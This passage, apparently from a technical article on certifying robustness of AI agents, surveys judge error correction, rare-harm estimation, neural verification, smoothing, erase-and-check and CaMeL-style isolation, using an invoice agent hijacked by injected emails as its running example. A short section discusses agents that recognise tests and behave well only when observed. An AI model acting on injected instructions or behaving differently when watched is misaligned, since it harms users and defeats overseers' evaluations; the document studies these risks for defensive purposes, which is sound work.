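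When a tester repeats attacks, the effective sample can be smaller than the number of runs. If a tester writes 30 attacks, runs each ten times and sees no harm, the 300 runs may provide only as much evidence about the tester's other attacks as 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without harm support an upper limit of about 10% on the rate of harm.

### From one attempt to 800

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

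> ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts has about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in 800 attempts. That chance stays below 1% only if the success rate per attempt is below about one in 80,000, and supporting that with 95% confidence would take roughly 240,000 test runs, all of them harmless.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than it predicts. Repeated attempts can also help less than it predicts, because some tasks may be easy to attack and others impossible. If attacks always succeed on one task in 1,000 and never on the rest, the success rate is 0.1% whether the attacker gets one attempt or 800. A developer therefore has to measure ASR@800 rather than calculate it from ASR@1.

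Repeating the same request word for word can help an attacker, because the model's answers vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

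### When the judge is wrong

That experiment produced more than 15 million answers, too many for people to read, so another language model judged them. With 10,000 answers per request, even rare judging errors affect many requests. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers will flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests, even if every answer is harmless.

This judge is probably much worse than that on borderline answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that the same judge had flagged as harmful at the same cut-off. By the paper's counts, 5,205 (78%) were harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages printed beside these counts, but its description of the ratings agrees with the counts.) Some of the answers came from plain repeated requests like those of Angell and colleagues, so the true figure for Llama-3.1-8B may be well below 74.0%.

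Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful runs it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless runs it flags. If h is the true harm rate, then

> judged rate = TPR × h + FPR × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives the correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

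> h = (judged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the invoice company's judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. A perfectly safe policy then has a judged rate of 2%, all from false alarms, which is twice the 1% bound. A policy exactly at the bound has a judged rate of 2.88%, so the judged rates of all policies within the bound differ by less than one percentage point. With these error rates, the judged rate is too high when the true rate is below about 17% and too low when it is above that.

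The company could move its pass mark to 2.88%, but it can only estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of runs that people have labelled. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) lower the pass mark to allow for this uncertainty, so that an unsafe policy's chance of passing is at most a level the company chooses, such as 5%. At that level, if people have labelled 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful runs and the judge labels 10,000 more, the pass mark falls to about 2.1%. A perfectly safe policy would then pass only about six times in ten. For a bound as low as 1%, the company would do better to have people read 300 runs of the policy itself. If none is harmful, that supports the bound without a judge.

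People can also read only the runs that the judge flags. If 1% of 10,000 runs are harmful, this judge flags about 288, 90 of them harmful and 198 harmless. Reading those 288 removes the false alarms, but people still don't see the ten harmful runs that the judge missed.

Misses are the more dangerous error, because they make an agent look safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, put its judge's TPR at around 20%, though it counted types of defect rather than conversation turns. If a judge with that TPR flags nothing in 300 runs, the true harm rate could still be almost 5%. If nobody has measured the TPR, a judged harm rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true rate.

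The correction also fails for a weak judge, because it divides by TPR − FPR. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when this difference is small. The four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were right little more than half the time on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. A judge that is right 55% of the time on such a set has a TPR − FPR of only 0.1, so the correction multiplies any error in the judged rate by ten. The set in *A Coin Flip for Safety* was unusually hard, because it left out the obvious refusals that the first judge had already cleared.

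Judges' accuracy also changed with the attack and the model. On plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Error rates measured on one agent may therefore be wrong for another, but Lee and colleagues' correction assumes they stay the same. Judges' mistakes can also change the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers accounted for false alarms.

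Checking the agent's actions by program, as AgentDojo does, avoids most of this for harms that somebody has specified in advance.

### Estimating harm too rare to sample

Some methods estimate a harm rate without waiting for the harm to occur by chance. One of them, importance sampling, makes the harm more common in the test and then corrects for the increase. Suppose one email in a million hijacks the invoice agent. A tester builds a generator that produces each of those emails 10,000 times as often, so that they make up one in 100, and counts each hijacking as 1/10,000 of a hit. A thousand emails give about ten hijackings, which count as 10/10,000 of a hit, and dividing that by 1,000 gives the original rate of one in a million. But if the generator hardly ever produces some kind of harmful email, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester may not be able to tell from the sample.

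*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this on very small models with one to four layers. The inputs were random tokens of a given type, and the rare event was a chosen token becoming the model's top prediction. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running the models on about four billion random inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls.

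Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find any input that triggers the event. It splits the model's internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than this method, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling. However, they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

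*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events. The recombination method tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events, because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be.

Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million event can be six successive one-in-ten events. It draws samples from a model fitted to the network's internal activity, keeps those closest to triggering the event, generates variations on them and repeats. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it outperformed the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much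 more than overestimates, recombination did best. A developer checking a harm bound has reason to prefer the method that tends to overestimate, but that tendency doesn't guarantee an upper limit in any particular case.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full answers from larger models. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted each answer by how probable it was under the original. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. They checked these estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and excluded requests where none of those samples was harmful, so the check can't confirm estimates much smaller than 10⁻⁴. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only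 on single requests to models that don't reason step by step.

The estimates varied greatly with wording. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but among 25 ordinary rewordings not meant as attacks, the highest estimate was 19%. A precise estimate for one δ may therefore reveal very little about its neighbours.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst query in a large deployment from a small test. They first measure each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it to a score, −log(−log p), and use the approximation

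> log(share of queries with a higher score) ≈ a × score + b

for the highest scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If the test has 1,000 queries, the line can be read off at one in 100,000 to predict the worst query among that many.

Tests of this forecasting method used requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. In a smaller test that sampled full answers, the average error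 was only a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt. Under those conditions, a developer can use a forecast to anticipate problems that a small test would miss. The assumption fails if a fraudster changes the wording after every failed attempt.

### Agents that recognise a test

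All these calculations also assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and does no harm in those, but does harm in 5% of all other runs. Its measured harm rate would be 0.5%, which appears to meet a 1% bound, but its harm rate in use would be 5%. More trials would only make the 0.5% estimate more precise. Tests could also overstate harm, if the agent takes less care with money it thinks is imaginary.

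Developers have reported signs that some recent models can tell when they are being tested. These reports make a low rate of harm in a test weaker evidence of a low rate in deployment, but they don't show how much more harm a model does in deployment.

Wu and Hilton discuss the extreme case of a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only when it thinks it is. They suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every input the model could receive in deployment a nonzero probability. But the probability of catastrophic behaviour could be extremely small. If only one of 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely strings triggers it, the method has to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰⁰ from zero. The rarest events in their experiments had a probability of about 10⁻⁹.

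## Proving a bound for a neural policy

A certificate for the invoice agent might read: "For any change of up to 20 tokens in the emails it reads, the agent pays an unlisted account in at most 1% of runs of up to 40 actions, with 99.9% confidence."

The guarantee means little without its harm measure, perturbation set, horizon and confidence level. The harm measure is payment to an unlisted account, so the certificate doesn't cover leaking the vendor list. The perturbation set is 20 changed tokens, so the guarantee doesn't apply if 21 are changed. The horizon is 40 actions, which is much harder to cover than one because a 1% risk per action can add up to 40% over the run. The confidence level matters for any proof that relies on random samples. If a developer certifies 1,000 emails separately at 99.9% confidence, about one of the certificates may be wrong.

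### Pushing an interval through a network

A toy driving policy brakes harder the further the car is from the centre of its lane. Its input x is the sensor's reading of that distance in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left. Two neurons compute

> h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x)

and the braking force is h₁ + h₂. The function max(0, ·) is called a ReLU. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the car is 0.2 metres right of centre and an attacker can shift the reading by up to 0.5, so x lies between −0.3 and 0.7. A force above 0.8 would make the car skid.

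Interval bound propagation computes a range for each neuron in turn. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 0.7, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3, so the force lies between 0 and 1.0. The range is correct but too wide to rule out a skid. A force of 1.0 would require the sensor to read 0.7 and −0.3 at once, which is impossible.

One remedy is to split the problem by the sign of x. If x is positive, h₂ is zero and the force is at most 0.7. If x is negative, h₁ is zero and the force is at most 0.3. The car therefore never skids.

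The other remedy is to bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a number. Over this range of readings, h₁ is at most 0.7x + 0.21, and h₂ is at most 0.21 − 0.3x. The sum is at most 0.4x + 0.42, which is 0.7 at its highest. Because both lines depend on the same x, this bound excludes the impossible combination without a split. In larger networks the bounds from these lines are usually somewhat loose, so modern tools combine them with splitting.

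### Why exact checking is hard

Once we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find its largest output exactly. But the number of possible on-off patterns doubles with each neuron, so 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ patterns, too many to check one by one.

Katz and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), presented a solver that avoids trying most combinations of active and inactive neurons. It extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs by temporarily letting a ReLU's input and output disagree. The solver then repairs the disagreements, and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when it has to. In many cases it needs no splits, according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a later extension to image networks. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and it handled networks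 ten times larger than earlier methods could.

They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input in a given set makes a ReLU network break a given rule. The proof turns logical formulas into networks. For example, the clause "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" becomes

> 1 − max(0, 1 − x − (1 − y) − z)

With 1 for true and 0 for false, this expression is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network adds up the clause values, and the total can reach the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies them all. A verifier that was always fast could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT, the problem used earlier to prove that finding a robust policy is hard. Checking a finished policy was easy in that proof, but when the policy is a neural network, even checking a single decision can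 be hard.

### How large a network the tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which each tool has to prove a property or find a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The largest network in the 2026 tasks was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. There were 18 questions about it, with six hours of computing time in total.

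Language models use the transformer architecture, which is harder to verify. The contest's vision transformer benchmark contained two networks, each with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Both had been shrunk, and a standard component replaced, to make verification feasible. Each verification problem covered one small photograph, in which the attacker could change every colour value by up to 1 on a scale of 255. The contest's sentence classifier had about 4,000 parameters. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that SecPO protects, is about 200 times larger than the biggest image classifier and 350,000 times larger than the vision transformers.

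The tools are improving quickly. The runner-up was a program that its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent. But a proof also has to match the software that runs. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers, so the software's result can differ from the proof's in cases very close to the limit.

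One of the smallest tasks, with a network of only 275 parameters, covers the longest horizon. It concerns a neural controller for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The verifier has to prove that a quantity called a Lyapunov function falls at every step, much as friction drains a pendulum's energy. If the function falls throughout a region bounded by one of its own contour lines, the drone can never leave that region, so a proof about one step covers the whole flight. The proof applies to a small network that imitates the drone's motion, and the task includes no attacker. The invoice agent has no comparable model of how suppliers and fraudsters will respond to it.

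### Bounding harm by smoothness

Another kind of certificate relies on the policy's Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that its action probabilities can change per unit of change in the observation. If L is 1, an attacker who can shift the observation by r = 0.01 can move at most one percentage point of probability from some actions to others.

Liu and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, use L to bound the total cost of a run in which the attacker alters every observation:

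> cost under attack ≤ cost limit + 2LrC × [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLr/(1 − γ)²] × [p + γ/(1 − γ)]

Here C is the largest cost of a single step, γ is the discount factor and p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step. With L = 1, r = 0.01, C = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 10%, the bound allows the cost to exceed its limit by

> 0.02 × (100 + 396) × 99.1 ≈ 983

But a policy that incurs the maximum cost at every step has a total discounted cost of only 100, so the bound, though true, permits almost ten times as much harm as the robot could possibly do. The excess drops below 100 only when L × r is below about 0.0025. Reducing it to 1 requires an L × r of about 0.00005, which means that no attack may move more than 0.005 percentage points of probability.

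For an attack on a single observation, a separate bound by Liu and colleagues gives an excess of 1.98 with the same numbers. Their bound for repeated attacks is larger partly because of the repetition and partly because of the formula. A simpler argument gives a smaller bound in this example. We can pair each attacked run with an unattacked one so that both take the same action at each step with probability at least 99%. The two runs are then still identical after t steps with probability at least 0.99ᵗ. If every step after the first difference has the maximum cost, the excess is about 50.

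That is still half the maximum, because the argument assumes that one wrong action ruins the rest of the run. A real car that briefly goes too fast can slow down again. A tighter proof would need to use such facts about the environment, but the only one either bound uses is the number p. The developer also has to know L. Testing pairs of observations only gives a lower limit on L, so the developer needs another proof about the network to get an upper limit.

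### Adding noise on purpose

In randomised smoothing, the developer makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on every copy and takes the most common decision. This doesn't require any knowledge of the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard guarantee in 2019, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* derives it in a more general form.

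Let the noise follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let p be the share of noisy copies on which the network's decision is safe. An attack that moves the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. We know p but not which copies are safe. In the worst case, the safe copies are those whose probability the move reduces most. They fill the region behind a flat boundary that lies ahead of the cloud's centre in the direction of the attack.

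For the space behind the boundary to contain a share p of the original cloud, the boundary has to be σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the centre. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the attack, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − d ahead of the new centre, so

> share of safe decisions under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

The safe decision keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which gives the certified radius:

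> d < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose a car's policy makes a safe decision on 99% of readings when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 km/h. Its majority decision is then safe for any sensor error below 2.33 km/h. This guarantee depends on the majority vote, because if the car acted on a single noisy reading, an error of 2 km/h could cut the share of safe decisions from 99% to 63%.

The developer has to estimate p by sampling, which limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all lead to a safe decision, they support a radius of only 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the method usually needs tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, which is impractical for a large model. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the input harder to read, so p tends to fall.

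#### From one decision to a whole run

For a policy that acts many times, we can treat all the observations in a run as one long input, with fresh noise at each step. An attacker who reacts to the agent complicates this, because the later perturbations depend on the earlier noise, so the attack no longer moves the cloud by a fixed amount. Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved in 2021 that the same formula still holds if the attacker has a fixed budget for the whole run. They called the method policy smoothing. In terms of harm, it gives

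> harm under attack ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(h) + B/σ)

where h is the share of harmful runs with noise but no attack. B is the attacker's total budget, the square root of the sum of the squared perturbations. An attacker who can shift every observation by r for T steps has a budget of r√T.

Suppose a policy does harm in 0.1% of noisy runs, and an attacker can shift each observation by a tenth of σ. The bound on the probability of harm is then 0.14% for a run of one step, 1.8% for 100 steps, and 53% for 1,000 steps. The guarantee weakens as runs get longer, but it covers the entire run and doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. It does require the policy to do its job on noisy observations.

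### Hiding words from a detector

A developer can't add Gaussian noise to a word, but can hide words at random. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* derives the resulting guarantee for a safety detector, a model that labels requests as harmful or harmless. The defence makes many copies of a request, hides each token in each copy with probability q, and takes a vote over the detector's labels for the copies.

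If an attacker has changed d tokens, all of them are hidden in a share qᵈ of the copies. In those copies the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. Therefore

> share of copies flagged under attack ≥ share flagged without attack − (1 − qᵈ)

Suppose the detector flags 95% of the copies of a harmful request before the attack, and the majority of copies determines the verdict. Hiding nine in ten tokens then guarantees protection against five changed tokens, while hiding half of them doesn't guarantee protection against even one. The researchers prove that this type of bound can't be improved if all we know about the detector is the share of copies it flags.

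Replacing tokens with random ones works slightly better than hiding them. On a standard set of harmful requests, a GPT-4o detector with random replacement had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. When the attacker could alter only a block of padding, a Llama-3-8B detector reached 6.41. Robustness measured by attacks is much higher than these proofs guarantee. Some randomised defences kept a measured robustness above 60% against the paper's strongest attack, which used a 20-token suffix. The researchers expect the true figure to be much lower, because the randomness makes damaging suffixes harder to find but does not eliminate them.

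#### A certificate with an error in it

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report much larger radii in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to classify requests with many tokens hidden. With 70% of the tokens visible, they report a median certified radius of eight tokens and almost no loss of general knowledge.

But their theorem doesn't match its proof. Let ρ be the probability that a copy shows none of the changed tokens. The proof requires the correct label to lead the other label by more than 2(1 − ρ), as a share of the copies. The theorem requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, which is exactly one less. A simple case shows the theorem is wrong. If 70% of the tokens are visible and the attacker changes one, 70% of the copies contain the change. A model that picks the wrong label whenever that token appears will get the majority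 decision wrong, so this setting can't guarantee even a radius of one.

The table compares the reported radii with the largest that the proof could allow. MMLU is a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Tokens visible | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 40% | 18 | 1 | 62.4% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

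With 90% of the tokens visible, MMLU accuracy was 68.3%. Protection against six changed tokens would therefore halve accuracy, if the vote were close enough to unanimous to certify anything. The attacks that Cheng and colleagues tried succeeded much less often against their system, but these tests do not prove a bound.

### Erase-and-check

Many jailbreaks add a string of tokens to a harmful request and leave the request itself intact. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al.) uses this fact in a procedure called erase-and-check, which relies on a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The procedure erases the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. It runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

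If an attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter flags the original as harmful, the procedure blocks the attack, whatever the added tokens are. This guarantees that the procedure catches at least as many attacked requests as the filter catches unattacked ones, so Kumar and colleagues could measure the certified detection rate without running an attack. The rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier they had trained for the purpose, though they tested the classifier on only 120 harmful requests.

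The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may add tokens, because the procedure has to try every place those tokens could be. For a prompt of n tokens, the number of versions grows as follows.

| Where the attacker may add up to d tokens | Versions to check | With n = 100 and d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | About n × d | About 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | Grows as nᵈ | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

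In the scattered case, the small classifier took 0.32 seconds per prompt when the procedure erased up to two tokens and 28 seconds when it erased up to six. Each extra check also adds a chance of blocking a harmless prompt by mistake. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the procedure still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with the classifier.

Kumar and colleagues don't certify that safe prompts get through the filter, since users have no reason to make their own requests look harmful. But a stranger who wanted to stop the invoice agent's work could add text to an email to make the filter block it.

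The proof also doesn't cover prompt injection. It requires that erasing the attacker's text leave a harmful request that the filter can recognise, as happens with a jailbreak. In a doctored invoice, the attacker's text is itself the harmful part, so erasing it leaves an ordinary invoice. The filter may still detect the injection in the full text, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

Some jailbreaks are also outside its scope. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check and five other defences with 100 publicly available jailbreaks, written as fluent role-play or hypothetical scenarios. In these prompts the harmful request runs through the whole text, so cutting out a short block does not reveal it. Erasing more tokens did not change how often the attacks succeeded.

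### Guarantees that assume something about the attack

Several recent guarantees depend on a property of attacks that a developer can measure but can't prove. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the answers. Its original proof assumes that an attacker's suffix always stops working once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces "always" with a probability, which the developer estimates from known attacks. This assumption is more realistic, but a new kind of suffix may keep working after such changes more often than the known ones did.

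*CausalArmor* (2026) gives a bound for prompt injection over a whole run. The defence sanitises a suspicious passage before the agent takes a sensitive action. If the agent can take M different harmful actions at each of T steps, then

> probability of any harmful action ≤ T × M × exp(−margin)

The margin measures how strongly the agent prefers the correct action to every harmful one after the passage is sanitised. With 20 steps and 50 possible harmful actions, a 1% bound requires a margin of about 11.5, which means the correct action must be about 100,000 times as probable as each harmful one. The proof assumes that the margin holds for every injection, but the experiments tested only some injections, and an attacker could look for one that leaves a smaller margin.

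Other work calls a statistical estimate a "certificate". *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) samples fake or misleading tools from a language model and measures how often an agent still picks a suitable one. In one setting it finds, with high confidence, that the agent does so at most 20% of the time. This is strong evidence of a weakness, but it describes an average over the sampled tools. A similar estimate of low harm therefore wouldn't limit the worst case.

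### Certifying one decision of an agent

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies a narrower part of an agent's work. The agent receives a record with labelled fields and numbers from a tool and proposes an action. A separate gate decides whether the agent may take that action. The record could be slightly wrong, so the gate approves the action only if it would be safe for every record within a set distance of the one received.

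In the paper's example, the record contains a risk score of 0.46, labeled as coming from a credit check, and the agent proposes to approve a transaction. The rule allows scores of up to 0.60 from a credit check but only up to 0.52 from a sanctions screen. The label may be wrong, and the score may be up to 0.10 too low. Either error alone would leave the score within the limit, since 0.56 is acceptable for a credit check and 0.46 is acceptable for a sanctions screen. But if both are wrong, the true score could be 0.56 from a sanctions screen, which breaks the rule. Two separate certificates, one for labels and one for numbers, would miss this. The gate instead bounds the score under every possible label, so it sends the transaction to a person.

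Delattre and colleagues tested gates on real card transactions whose records looked safe as received, but for which some record within the allowed distance was unsafe. A 32-billion-parameter language model used as the gate approved 92% of these transactions. The exact version of their own gate approved none. On ordinary traffic, the exact gate cleared 57% of card transactions and 46% of decisions in a telemetry dataset without human help. When no explicit rule existed and the gate had to learn one from examples, the share cleared fell to between 2% and 14%. Learned gates also certify only that their own decisions are stable, so they can approve an unsafe action if they have learned the rule badly.

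The certificate depends on fresh records. Scores on the same card drifted beyond the allowed distance after about ten seconds. As the permitted delay grew, the share of wrongly approved actions across the system rose from 1.8% to 7.1%. All of the wrongly approved actions were outside the certified set.

The bound also covers only a single decision, and proving it separately for each decision isn't enough to cover a whole run. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains why for models with tampered training data. A certificate for one token of an answer assumes that all earlier tokens are unchanged, so if the attacker can alter an early token, the certificates for later ones no longer apply. An agent's later actions depend on its earlier ones in the same way.

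### Small edits and arbitrary text

The valid certificates for text cover a handful of changed tokens, or about 20 tokens added in a known place. A fraudster who emails the invoice agent can write hundreds of tokens, and even a plain instruction to use different bank details might need 30.

A larger radius wouldn't necessarily help, because most of these proofs show that a decision stays the same under every edit in the set. That suits a detector, since a request for help with a bomb is still harmful with two words changed, but a payment sometimes should change after a small edit. When a genuine supplier's next invoice is for €1,940 instead of €1,840, the agent should pay the new amount, even if the two invoices differ by a single token. An agent whose payments were certified against any one-token edit would have to pay the same amount for both.

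An agent can vary its actions and still satisfy a bound on harm. For example, it could pay whatever amount is on the invoice but never pay an unlisted account. To prove that it never would, a developer would have to show that no possible email could make the model pay one, and none of the methods above can do that for a large language model.

The gate in *CAGE* reads only the labelled fields, so an injected message, whatever its text, can influence what the agent proposes but can't affect whether the gate approves a given proposal. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also proves a theorem that holds when the attacker chooses all the untrusted input, but the theorem concerns the software that controls where that input can go, not the model's judgement.

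## Meeting the bound by limiting what the agent can do

A developer can restrict which of the model's actions the surrounding software will carry out. If the payment tool accepts only accounts in the company's vendor records, no email can make the agent pay any other account. The bound on that harm then holds for any text the model might read, so the developer doesn't have to prove how the model will behave.

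In the formal problem, this removes policies before the optimisation starts. Let A be the set of actions that the software blocks. The developer then solves

> minimise F(π) over the policies π that never take an action in A

If A includes every action that counts as harm, H(π, δ) is zero for every δ, including attacks that nobody thought to put in Δ. Every remaining policy meets the bound, so ordinary training is enough.

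However, the software also removes some policies that would have met the bound. For example, an agent that pays new suppliers and does harm in 0.5% of runs under the worst attack would meet a 1% limit, but the software rules it out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept such losses in a 2025 paper on design patterns for agents, which Willison quotes. Their patterns constrain agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

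### CaMeL: planning before reading

Without its payment tool, the invoice agent would be safe, but it would also be useless. A finer rule has to treat an account number from the vendor records differently from one in an email, so the software must track where each value came from. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this. CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, a program that carries out the agent's plan (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

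Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to pay the printing firm's latest invoice.

1. A planning model reads the manager's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account, and makes the payment.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It stores the text of the email in a variable, which the planning model never sees.
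3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the amount and account. It has no tools, so an injected instruction can only change the values it returns.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. It also records which other values went into it.
5. Before each tool call, a rule written by the developer checks the tags and allows or blocks the call. For example, one of CaMeL's rules lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from the user.

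If an invoice contains a request for the vendor list, the attack fails at the third step because the plan has no instruction to send the list. An invoice with a fraudster's account number passes that step because the plan includes a payment. Only a rule at the fifth step can block the payment, for example by requiring the account number to come from the manager or the vendor records.

Garby and colleagues counted how often each kind of protection matters in AgentDojo's banking tasks. In 97 of the 144 pairs of user and attacker tasks, the plan would never contain the calls the attacker needs. In the other 47, the attacker could also use the planned calls, so security depends on the rules.

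The isolation also depends on the plan being specific. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guarantee prevents untrusted data from adding branches to the plan, but not from choosing between existing ones. In one of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its rules, the planning model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Text in the file could then trigger any action, and an injection succeeded without adding anything to the plan.

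### What isolation and rules cost

CaMeL's planning model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen, so it must know the format of a search result in advance. An ordinary agent can look at the result and then decide what to do. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the format of the results to every tool description before the system worked reasonably well.

Later tests found larger losses in task performance than early accounts had reported. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), for instance, described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of undefended agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested isolation alone, without permission rules, on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

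The rules further reduce how often the agent completes its task. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 attempts with GPT-5.2 and 34 of 48 with MiMo-v2.5 when the rules were off. With the rules on, it completed 18 of 48 with each model.

CaMeL's results on the full AgentDojo benchmark vary with the model and software. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 30.0% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini, less than half the rate of the undefended agent. In the tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and resisted all 629 attacks. The SecureClaw system completed 59 tasks, but four attacks succeeded against it.

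Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks. They compared it with their own system, which checks plans before running them. On 22 of the 48 tasks that CaMeL failed, neither system's plan did what the user wanted. On another 17, both systems' rules blocked the plan. A better planning model should complete many of the first 22, but it can complete a blocked task only if the rules allow another way to do it.

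Longer tasks are harder to plan in advance. A plan for clicking through windows on a computer has to allow for every pop-up and failed click. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), such plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark.

### Leaks in the tracking

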